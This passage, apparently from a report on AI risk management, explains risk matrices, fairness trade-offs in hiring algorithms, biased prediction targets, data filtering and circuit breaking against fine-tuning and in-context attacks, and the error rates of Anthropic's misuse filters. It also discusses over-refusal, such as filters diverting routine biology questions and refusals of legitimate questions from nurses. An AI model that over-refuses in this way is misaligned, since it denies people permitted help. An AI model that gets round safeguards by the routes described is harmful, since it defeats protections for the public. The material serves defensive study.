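Reversals like this are especially common when the rarer harms are the more severe ones. In that case, a team could do better by ranking the risks at random, according to an account of Cox's work on the project management blog Eight to Late (2009). The same account adds that, in practice, rarer harms are quite often the more severe ones.

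A third fault is false precision, which is worst where there is no base rate, or record of how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose the provider wants to rate the risk that ten employers with the same program will all reject the same person. Nobody has counted such cases, so on a five-point scale one manager might guess a likelihood of 2 and another 4. Multiplied by a severity of 4, these guesses give scores of 8 and 16, and either score looks as reliable as one based on 20,000 applications. The ratings also show only order, so a likelihood of 4 needn't be twice a likelihood of 2, and multiplying ratings has no clear meaning. The risk priority numbers in failure mode and effects analysis have the same problem.

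*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the labels with real quantities, given as ranges and probabilities. The provider can do this where it has test results, for example by writing that the program misses between 13% and 29% of qualified older applicants. For the ten employers, it might have to write "between 0.1% and 20%". That range is too wide to help rank the harm, so the team should find out more before ranking it.

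Defenders of grids usually argue that they structure a discussion. If a lawyer rates a harm's severity as 5 and an engineer rates it as 2, they may discover that the lawyer was thinking about the applicant and the engineer about the employer. Grids are also quick to use and require no knowledge of statistics.

This is a fair defence of the conversation, which works best if people write down their ratings and reasons separately before they meet. Otherwise, the first person to speak can influence the rest. The Knockri form also supports the conversation, because anyone can compare the published answers and see where they conflict. But the defence doesn't justify using the scores to divide up a budget, and when Cox wrote, there was little rigorous research on whether grids improve decisions. Cox's minimum standard is that every risk in a grid's top category should be larger than every risk in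 its bottom one. A team whose grid meets this standard can use it to separate the extremes, but should compare the harms in the middle another way.

### Two designs for the ranking program

Even with perfect ratings, there would still be a choice to make between groups. Suppose the provider can offer two designs and knows from testing how many qualified people the employer would reject in a year using each one.

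| Wrongly rejected | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 (4,000 applicants) | 300 (7.5%) | 96 (2.4%) |
| Everyone else (16,000 applicants) | 100 (0.6%) | 384 (2.4%) |
| Total (20,000 applicants) | 400 (2.0%) | 480 (2.4%) |

A grid that used only the overall rates would probably put both designs in the same cell, even though moving from A to B spares 204 older applicants and harms 284 younger ones.

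If the aim is to minimise total wrongful rejections, A is better because it wrongly rejects 80 fewer people. This rule counts every applicant equally. An applicant who didn't know her age would have a 2.0% chance of wrongful rejection under A and 2.4% under B, so she might choose A out of self-interest. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to argue for maximising average welfare.

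The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice and reached a different conclusion, that people would want to protect whoever ended up worst off. Applied to age groups, that rule favours B, because the highest rate for any group falls from 7.5% to 2.4%. (Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so extending the argument to one employer's software is a stretch.)

Equalising the rates also favours B, but for a different reason. Suppose a third design, C, wrongly rejected 96 older applicants, the same as B, and only 100 of the others. Neither group would be worse off than under B, and 284 fewer people would be wrongly rejected. A team that cared only about equal rates would still choose B, because C's rates are 2.4% for older applicants and 0.6% for the others. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It is a good reason to treat a gap between groups as a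 warning and look for ways to help the group that does worse, without making equality the only goal.

Whether the groups' error rates are equal also depends on the denominator the team uses. The percentages above are shares of all applicants. If half of the older applicants but only a quarter of the younger ones were qualified, B would wrongly reject 4.8% of qualified older applicants and 9.6% of qualified younger ones. B's rates would no longer be equal, but its higher rate would still be below A's higher rate of 15%.

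The total counts every wrongful rejection as equally harmful. If older applicants take longer to find another job, each wrongful rejection harms them more. B does less harm overall if a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.4 times as bad for someone over 50 as for a younger applicant (284 divided by 204). The choice therefore depends partly on principles and partly on facts the provider can investigate, by asking rejected applicants of different ages how long they stayed out of work.

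### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

All of these rules compare designs with each other, so they always select one. A rights threshold is a condition that a design must meet before any comparison, and no benefit can make up for failing it.

For instance, the provider could decide that no age group may have more than twice the wrongful rejection rate of another. Design B passes, but Design A fails because its rate for older applicants is 12 times the rate for everyone else. With that ratio, A would fail even if it saved the employer a million dollars a year or wrongly rejected only 100 people in total. If the provider also decided that no group's rate may exceed 2%, both designs would fail, a result that none of the comparison rules can produce, and the provider would have to improve the program or not sell it.

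Similarly, under the UN principles, a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights in its operations, according to the commentary that Shift publishes. For example, an employer could not excuse Design A by paying to train older workers.

A threshold can also protect interests that error rates don't measure. *From Human Resources to Human Rights* names five rights that hiring algorithms can affect: work, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and free association. If Design B achieved its equal rates by reading applicants' private messages, it could satisfy a limit on differences between age groups and still violate applicants' privacy.

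It is hard to decide where to set the threshold. Every hiring method sometimes rejects a qualified person because of their age, so a rule that allowed no risk of discrimination would forbid interviews as well as software. A workable threshold has to apply to something the provider can measure or guarantee, such as a rate or access to an appeal. Somebody has to use judgement to choose a number such as "twice the rate", and a program just under that threshold is hardly better than one just over it.

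The law does not always set an absolute limit on discrimination. In Britain, for example, an employer can defend even direct age discrimination in court by showing that it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The court has to weigh the discrimination against the aim, so a provider that wants an absolute limit on age differences has to set one stricter than the law.

### Who should decide

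Often nobody weighs the harms against each other. Engineers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible overall, so the provider could end up with Design A without ever discussing age. The first task is therefore to show the alternatives to someone with the authority to choose.

The provider understands the program best but also wants to sell it. The employer is responsible for its hiring and benefits from doing it quickly. Applicants bear the consequences, but their interests differ, since someone aged 55 has reason to prefer B and someone aged 30 has reason to prefer A. A vote among applicants would not resolve this fairly, because the younger group is four times as large. Legislators and regulators have a better claim to settle conflicts between groups of citizens, but they can't examine every program.

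It makes sense to divide the work. Law and regulators set the minimum that every design must meet. Engineers report what each design would do and how uncertain the figures are. Representatives of older and younger applicants help the employer choose a rule, preferably before anyone has seen which design it favours, because a rule chosen in advance is harder to bend than an explanation given afterwards of why the cheaper design was fair. A senior manager who isn't judged on the launch date then makes the final choice and publishes the reasons.

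Canada's approval rules partly follow this logic, since higher-impact projects need more senior approval. But the people running a project usually fill in the form that sets its impact level. Two human resources staff at the Secretariat completed the Knockri assessment. They reported consulting lawyers, privacy staff and academics, among others, but listed neither job candidates nor a trade union. The 2025 form includes both "Clients or their representatives" and "Bargaining agents" as groups a department can name.

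### Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf

Whichever design the employer chooses, some residual risk remains. A company that accepts a risk to its own money bears any loss itself. If it accepts the residual risk of Design B, the harm falls on 480 other people a year, most of whom will never know. "Acceptance" here means that the company permits these people to be exposed to the risk, not that they have consented to it.

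Consent would be difficult to get in any case. The Knockri candidates could choose an in-person interview instead, but an applicant who needs the job has no real alternative if the notice reads "by applying, you agree to automated ranking".

ISO/IEC's product-safety guide defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. An employer therefore can't make a risk tolerable just by signing a form. It needs a reason that the people exposed could recognise as fair, for example that recruiters working without the program wrongly reject more qualified applicants (900 a year), and more of them over 50. If recruiters wrongly reject only 350, the program makes things worse for applicants to save the employer money, which is much harder to defend to them.

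The record of the decision should therefore describe the risk in terms of the people affected. Readers can't tell from "Residual bias risk: low" what the manager has agreed to. A more honest entry would include the expected number of wrongful rejections (480, including 96 people over 50), the manager's name, the reason for choosing this design over the alternatives, and the date the permission expires. It would also explain how a wrongly rejected applicant can get the mistake corrected, which the employer owes her because it accepted the risk on her behalf.

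## Which changes to purpose, data and model reduce harm?

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard from the design, then add protection against whatever they can't remove, and finally tell users about the risk that remains. The EU's AI Act requires the same order for high-risk AI systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A stricter earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

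The order matters most for people who never use the system. Suppose the ranking program treats career breaks as missing data and so each year ranks 100 qualified applicants too low. If the provider corrects how the program handles career breaks, all 100 benefit without recruiters having to do anything. If the provider instead adds a human check that catches 60% of the mistakes, 40 people still lose out. If it only puts a warning in the manual, which applicants don't get, and half the recruiters read it and half of those act on it, 75 people lose out.

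This order is only a default. A design change can fail, have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits or harm somebody else, so a team has to test it like any other measure.

### Choosing a task the system can do well enough

The most thorough design change is to narrow or drop the system's task. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether to do this before anyone writes code. The development team compares the performance the task requires with the performance it can realistically expect, and treats a shortfall as a reason to change the idea. The researchers based the method on 774 examples of AI, including 261 cases of harm.

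The method uses seven grids, each with three levels on each axis. Three of them address the main questions:

- Will the system perform well enough to be useful?
- Will it perform worse for some groups, and how much would that matter?
- How common will its errors be, and how severe?

The other four help a team answer these questions. They cover how good the data is, which important facts it lacks, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily people can spot and correct them.

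One of the paper's examples compares two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and hotline staff use the prediction when deciding whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. A false alarm can lead to a family being separated unjustly, and a missed case can lead to a child's death, so the tool would have to perform extremely well. But the county's records are incomplete and often out of date, and low-income and minority families are over-represented in them. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the tool was unlikely to perform well enough.

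The county's second system, Hello Baby, makes a similar prediction about newborns from the same kind of records, but the county uses this prediction to offer families voluntary help. Moderate performance is enough for this purpose because a false alarm gives a family information it didn't need, and a family the model misses can still use services that are open to everyone.

The provider of the ranking program could narrow the program's task in the same way. Suppose recruiters have time to read 300 of every 1,000 applications. If the program chooses those 300, each mistake can keep somebody from getting a job. If recruiters choose their 300 as before and the program suggests 50 more from the other 700, an applicant it overlooks is no worse off than she would be without it. This saves the employer no labour, and saving labour may have been the reason it wanted the program. The employer may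 also be tempted to cut the recruiters' own reading to 100 applications later, and most applicants' chances would then depend on the program again.

Using numbers makes the comparison harder to distort. If recruiters working alone miss 10% of qualified applicants over 50, the program has to miss fewer than 10% to be an improvement for them. In the earlier prototype test, it missed an estimated 20%, with a plausible range of 13% to 29%, so even the low end of that range is too high. A team without a prototype must estimate the rate from similar systems, and people who want to build a system tend to make optimistic estimates.

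Similarities between systems can also mislead developers. Thomson Reuters, an information company, first sold fraud detection software to banks and shops. There, the software has clean transaction records and can hold a suspicious payment until somebody reviews it. A version for public benefits uses poorer data, including social media and credit reports, to judge people who may depend on the money. Saxena and colleagues report that this version left about 600,000 people in California without benefits.

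The grids are a sensible aid to discussion, but the evidence for them is thin. Saxena and colleagues demonstrated them on three pairs of systems whose results they already knew and did not test whether teams that use them choose better projects. The levels are words such as "moderate" and "excellent", so an enthusiastic team can rate its idea however it likes. The grids also leave out unintended privacy violations. Hello Baby looks much safer than the screening tool on all three main questions, yet it still requires the county to analyse the records of families who have just had a baby.

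### Predicting the right thing

After settling on a task, a team has to choose a target, the quantity the model learns to predict. A bad target can harm a whole group even if the model predicts it accurately.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that American hospitals and insurers use to find patients with complex needs. Patients with high scores can get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

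The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually need more care, but people who have trouble getting care receive less of it, so they cost less, however sick they are.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They tested whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. If H is a patient's number of active chronic conditions and R is the score, an unbiased score satisfies

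E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E means the average. In words, the average number of conditions should be the same for both groups at every score.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern. The model did predict costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions.

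To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Race was not one of the model's inputs, so the manufacturer could not have solved the problem by deleting it. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. They compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

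| Target | Share of all patients' costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting patients' health instead of their cost nearly doubled the proportion of selected patients who were Black. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money.

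The study also supports prioritising changes to a system's design over protective measures. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

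The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a large improvement for a change that didn't alter the rest of the model. But it is a reduction in a calculated measure of bias, and the paper doesn't report whether more Black patients got help or became healthier. The measure may also understate the remaining gap, because a chronic condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who struggle to get care probably get fewer diagnoses.

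Changing the target also leaves some people worse off. If the programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker patient means somebody else no longer gets it. That could be a person with a single, very expensive illness, who scored high on cost but scores low on number of conditions.

In the ranking program, the equivalent of cost is past hiring decisions. The provider could replace them with recruiters' new judgements of old applications, as in the prototype test, or with the later job performance of new staff. Performance is a weaker target than it sounds, because the employer has no such records for people it rejected and, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, supervisors' ratings can be biased too.

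Developers can sometimes reduce harm by having a system predict less detailed categories. Saxena and colleagues mention image-recognition systems that labelled female doctors as nurses. A developer can avoid this error by labelling both doctors and nurses as "medical professionals", though the system is then no use to anyone who needs to tell them apart.

### Adding the people the data leave out

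Even with a good target, a model learns little about groups that have few records in its training data. Suppose a provider has 10,000 training records, and only 50 are from applicants aged over 50 with long career breaks. The provider can rebalance the data by copying those 50 records or deleting some of the others.

Copying records is easy, but 50 records copied 20 times still describe only 50 people. If most of them happened to work in banking, the model may learn that career breaks are fine for bankers. Deleting other people's records throws away information and can make the model less accurate for everyone else.

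Collecting new records is slower but adds real information. If the provider pays recruiters $15 to assess each application, 1,000 more applications would cost $15,000, plus the cost of finding them. Applicants also have to hand over personal data, so the provider should ask only for what it needs.

More data can't correct wrong labels. If past recruiters unfairly rejected older applicants, a model trained on extra records of those decisions will learn the same prejudice more reliably. Saxena and colleagues warn that attempts to correct severely biased data can amplify the bias, and that developers typically use the same flawed data to judge whether the correction worked.

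### Removing dangerous material before training

A language model can learn information from its training data that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers can filter out such material before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used biology questions that relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves.

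The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list, and more than 90% of documents passed because they contained too few of these terms. A small model then checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as too close to the unwanted subject. This second stage used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set. In a smaller set used late in training, the second stage cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering by a list of terms alone therefore probably removes a lot of harmless science.

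The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, whereas previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps of training on the unwanted subject.

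This is strong evidence that filtering can remove specific knowledge, but the protection is limited. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can run that many steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers may find it harder to get suitable text than to run the training, since the dataset and tests used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

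Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has since tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3.

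One likely reason is that Moonshot filtered late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept general coding tasks. Hacking skill is also harder to isolate than a set of facts, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has many of the skills it needs to exploit them.

The released model is still very capable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that the model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing open models beyond what the best closed ones could already do, and it may have achieved that. But nobody can recall an open model after release, while a closed model's provider can at least block users who attack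 people with it.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to people with good reasons to ask. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old code for flaws, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing defenders which ones matter.

### Changing how much each record counts

A team can keep all its records and change how much the model learns from each. This is called reweighting. A common formula, from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, is

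weight = (group's share of all records × outcome's share of all records) ÷ share of records with both

Suppose the provider has to keep past hiring decisions as its target for now. Of its 10,000 records, 20% belong to people over 50, 30% belong to people the employer hired, and 2% belong to people over 50 whom the employer hired. Each record in this last group gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 3, so it counts three times as much as it would without weighting.

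| Training records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, hired | 200 | 3.00 | 600 |
| Over 50, rejected | 1,800 | 0.78 | 1,400 |
| Everyone else, hired | 2,800 | 0.86 | 2,400 |
| Everyone else, rejected | 5,200 | 1.08 | 5,600 |

The employer had hired 10% of the older applicants and 35% of the others. Weighting the data makes both rates 30%, so a model trained on it is less likely to associate age with being a bad candidate.

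The formula assumes that the employer should have hired both groups at the same rate. If one group was better qualified for these jobs, the weights replace one distortion with another. They also have the same weakness as copied records, because 200 people now count as 600.

A fairness constraint works on the model's results. The training software looks for the most accurate model that keeps the difference between groups below a limit. Alternatively, the team adds a penalty for the difference, and the software minimises

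wrongful rejections + λ × gap between the groups' rates, in percentage points

where λ is a number the team chooses. If λ is zero, the software prefers Design A from the earlier comparison (400 wrongful rejections and a gap of 6.9 points) to Design B (480 and no gap). It prefers B once λ is above about 11.6, which means treating each point of the gap as seriously as 12 wrongful rejections. The choice between the two groups is then a number that others can see and question.

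Training software has to approximate these counts, so a model can stay within the limit on its training data but exceed it on new applicants. No constraint satisfies every idea of fairness. If qualified people are more common in one group than another, a program that misses the same share of qualified people in each group will usually be unequal in some other way, such as the share of highly ranked people who are qualified.

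### Removing features that stand in for age

Hiding applicants' ages from a program may not stop it from penalising age, because a CV contains other clues. These include the graduation year and the length of the career, but also outdated software or an O-level, an exam that schools in England replaced in the 1980s. The health-care score similarly disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

The provider can look for these stand-ins by training a second model to guess which of two applicants is over 50 from the features the ranking program still uses. Random guesses would be right half the time. If the second model is right 90% of the time, the ranking program can still infer which applicant is over 50. The provider then removes the most revealing features, or makes them less precise, and repeats the test.

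With invented figures, the steps from Design A to Design B might look like this:

| Version of the program | Second model picks the older applicant | Over 50, wrongly rejected | Everyone else, wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 95% | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Without graduation year | 92% | 290 | 112 | 402 |
| Also records any career over ten years as "more than ten" | 70% | 190 | 240 | 430 |
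| Also reweights the training records (Design B) | 70% | 96 | 384 | 480 |

Removing the graduation year barely reduces the harm because career length reveals nearly the same information. Making career length less precise reduces the harm much more, but it also hides real experience, so the program makes more mistakes overall. If recruiters read the same number of applications under each design, 80 of the places that go to qualified people under Design A go to unqualified people under Design B.

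Not all older applicants gain, because someone whose main strength is 30 years in the trade now looks the same as someone with 11 years. The provider could instead ask about experience with particular equipment, which is more relevant to the job and reveals less about age.

Removing a feature can also harm performance less than tests suggest. If the graduation year helps the program copy past prejudice but has little to do with who would do the job well, removing it makes the program worse at predicting past decisions but better at finding good staff. A provider that measured only how well the program predicted past decisions would wrongly conclude that making it fairer had made it less accurate.

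### Training language models away from harmful answers

Chatbots need a different approach because they can write almost anything, and developers can't list every wrong answer in advance. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it towards the higher-rated ones.

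Developers can also change how a model processes dangerous subjects. In a technique called circuit breaking, they train the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity, while its response to ordinary text stays the same.

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. The two methods performed about equally well against plain questions and against prompts designed to get round the safeguards. When the researchers trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly became ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge. A company that only wanted to adapt an open model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident. This matters less for a closed model if its provider controls any further training.

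Circuit breaking stopped models from using a risky passage included in the prompt, where filtering was weak. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. None of these models withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would block the true information. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

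Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive and may even need to have seen abuse to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to filter out dangerous facts and use training to prevent bad behaviour. The experiments used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may differ for today's systems.

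Training a model to refuse also makes some people worse off. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and someone leaving a violent partner may need to know how stalkers track phones. If a developer tests only whether the model refuses dangerous requests, refusing both of these people won't lower its score.

### Checking that the harm has not moved

Any of these changes can reduce the harm a team is measuring and increase one that it isn't.

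| Change | Main cost | Who could be worse off | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | The system saves less work | People the wider system would have helped | Whether users have started relying on it for more than its task |
| New target | Experts have to define and measure it | People who did well under the old target | Outcomes that the new target leaves out, for each group |
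| Rebalanced or extra data | Collection, labelling and loss of privacy | Groups whose records now make up a smaller share | Error rates on new records from every group |
| Filtered data | Computing power and lost harmless text | Doctors, scientists and security staff | Harmless tasks on related subjects, and whether further training restores the knowledge |
| Reweighting or a fairness constraint | Often more errors overall | People in other groups who were just above the cut-off | Each type of error, for each group and for smaller groups within it |
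| Removal of stand-ins | Lost information about the job | People whose strengths the feature recorded | Whether a second model can still guess the hidden characteristic |
| Training against harmful answers | Examples, ratings and needless refusals | People whose legitimate questions sound dangerous | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |

Totals can hide such a shift. Suppose a new version of the ranking program reduces wrongful rejections from 480 a year to 470. It may have spared ten people and harmed nobody new, or it may have spared 150 and wrongly rejected 140 others. The provider can find out by running both versions on the same applications, none of them used to build either version, and checking everyone whose result changed. If 90 of the 140 trained abroad, the new version has mostly moved the harm to foreign-trained applicants, a group nobody was monitoring.

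Some harm can also move outside the software, where this comparison won't detect it. Even if the program no longer uses graduation years, a recruiter who opens the CV can still see them.

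## Which safeguards reduce the harm that remains?

Developers can rarely design out every hazard, so they also put safeguards around the model, such as filters, human checks and complaint procedures. Removing a hazard is preferable because safeguards have to work every time the model makes a mistake. The provider of the ranking program only has to remove graduation dates once, while a recruiter has to check low-ranked applications carefully for every vacancy.

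### How a hazard becomes a safeguard

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) show in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* how a team can get from a hazard to a safeguard, using the example of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the chatbot and listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50.

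One hazard was that staff had no central place to monitor the system's performance. The corresponding requirement was that staff must be able to see how the system is performing. The first safeguard was a dashboard with automatic alerts. The researchers then analysed the dashboard in the same way as the rest of the system. They realised that the operator might not check it regularly, might miss a problem, or might stop looking after too many notifications. They therefore added a procedure for tracking and eliminating false alerts, and made someone responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

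No change to the model could have done this job. But Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards and didn't test them in a working product. One of their safeguard ideas could also create a new hazard. To improve the recommendations, they suggested letting users connect their social media accounts, which would give the system much more personal data to leak.

A team can ask how each of its safeguards might fail. For the ranking program, the answers might be:

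| Safeguard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Sends unreadable CVs to a recruiter instead of ranking them | The program misreads a CV without noticing |
| Output filter | Holds back a ranking in which one age group does far worse than usual | "Usual" was already unfair |
| Limit on permissions | The program can rank applications but can't send emails | The employer lifts the limit to save time |
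| Referral to a person | A recruiter reads every application with a borderline score | The program gives a good applicant a very low score, so nobody reads her application |
| Slower interface | The system holds rejections for two days so that recruiters can cancel them | Recruiters never look at them again |
| Staged release | One employer uses the program for three months before others can buy it | The next employer hires for different jobs |
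| Warnings and training | Recruiters learn what the score measures | They forget, or new staff miss the course |
| Complaint and repair | A rejected applicant can ask for a second reading | She doesn't know that a program ranked her |

### Filters and rare harms

A filter checks what goes into a model or what comes out. Many filters are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous. A filter can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm about something harmless. If the harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate means most of what the filter blocks is harmless.

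Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested a filter for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The filter checks the agent's actions before they take effect. gu-log (2026) reports that the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that it should have stopped. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a million actions would include 100 harmful ones. At the reported rates, the filter would catch 83 of them and block about 4,000 harmless actions, or about 48 for each harmful one it caught.

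The ratio depends heavily on how common the harm is, even though the filter is equally accurate in every row of this table:

| Harmful actions | Caught, per million actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked for each harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 415 | 85 | 3,998 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 48 |
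| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 482 |

The Claude Code filter has two stages. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. If 100 of every million actions were harmful, it would catch 93 of them and block about 85,000 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would spare 81,000 of those harmless actions but let ten more harmful ones through. The second stage is worth adding if a harmful action would delete a file that has a backup, but not if it could help someone start an epidemic.

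Screening in two stages can also save computing power. Anthropic describes a filter for chatbots that runs a lightweight check of the model's internal activity on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing power the chatbot needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on it, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 500 requests per million. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 could be harmful, so the filter would refuse at least four harmless requests for each harmful one.

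Published error rates don't transfer well to other uses. The miss rate for the Claude Code filter comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The measured rate also depends on which cases the testers choose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on maintenance jobs, such as restarting services and clearing out old files, where the filter missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. To know how a filter will perform on its own work, a company has to test it there.

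### Anthropic's broad filter and its later pause

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model with unusually strong hacking skills only to selected organisations that protect software. This was a staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group and widens access as its safeguards improve. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Filters looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user about the switch. In tests by one of Anthropic's outside partners, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks.

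The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but much more often for some users than for others. A biology student would have met them constantly, while a novelist might never have noticed them. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the filters also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse.

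Anthropic had expected many false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests because this "safety margin" makes harmful ones less likely to get through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

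If the new filter catches everything harmful that the old one did, at least 85% of the biology requests the old one diverted were harmless. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. The 85% therefore measures how much less often the filter interrupts people, and outsiders can't tell whether it became less safe.

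*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until it could improve its misuse filters. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

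A pause protects people who never use the model, and it does so without blocking thousands of legitimate requests. But it keeps a useful model from everyone and lasts only as long as the company is willing to lose sales. Anthropic's decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept that loss. It's too early to know whether the pause prevented any harm.

### How ChatGPT answers people in distress

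OpenAI combined several safeguards to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In September 2025 it began testing a system that can switch a sensitive conversation to a model better suited to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025). On October 3 OpenAI updated its default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

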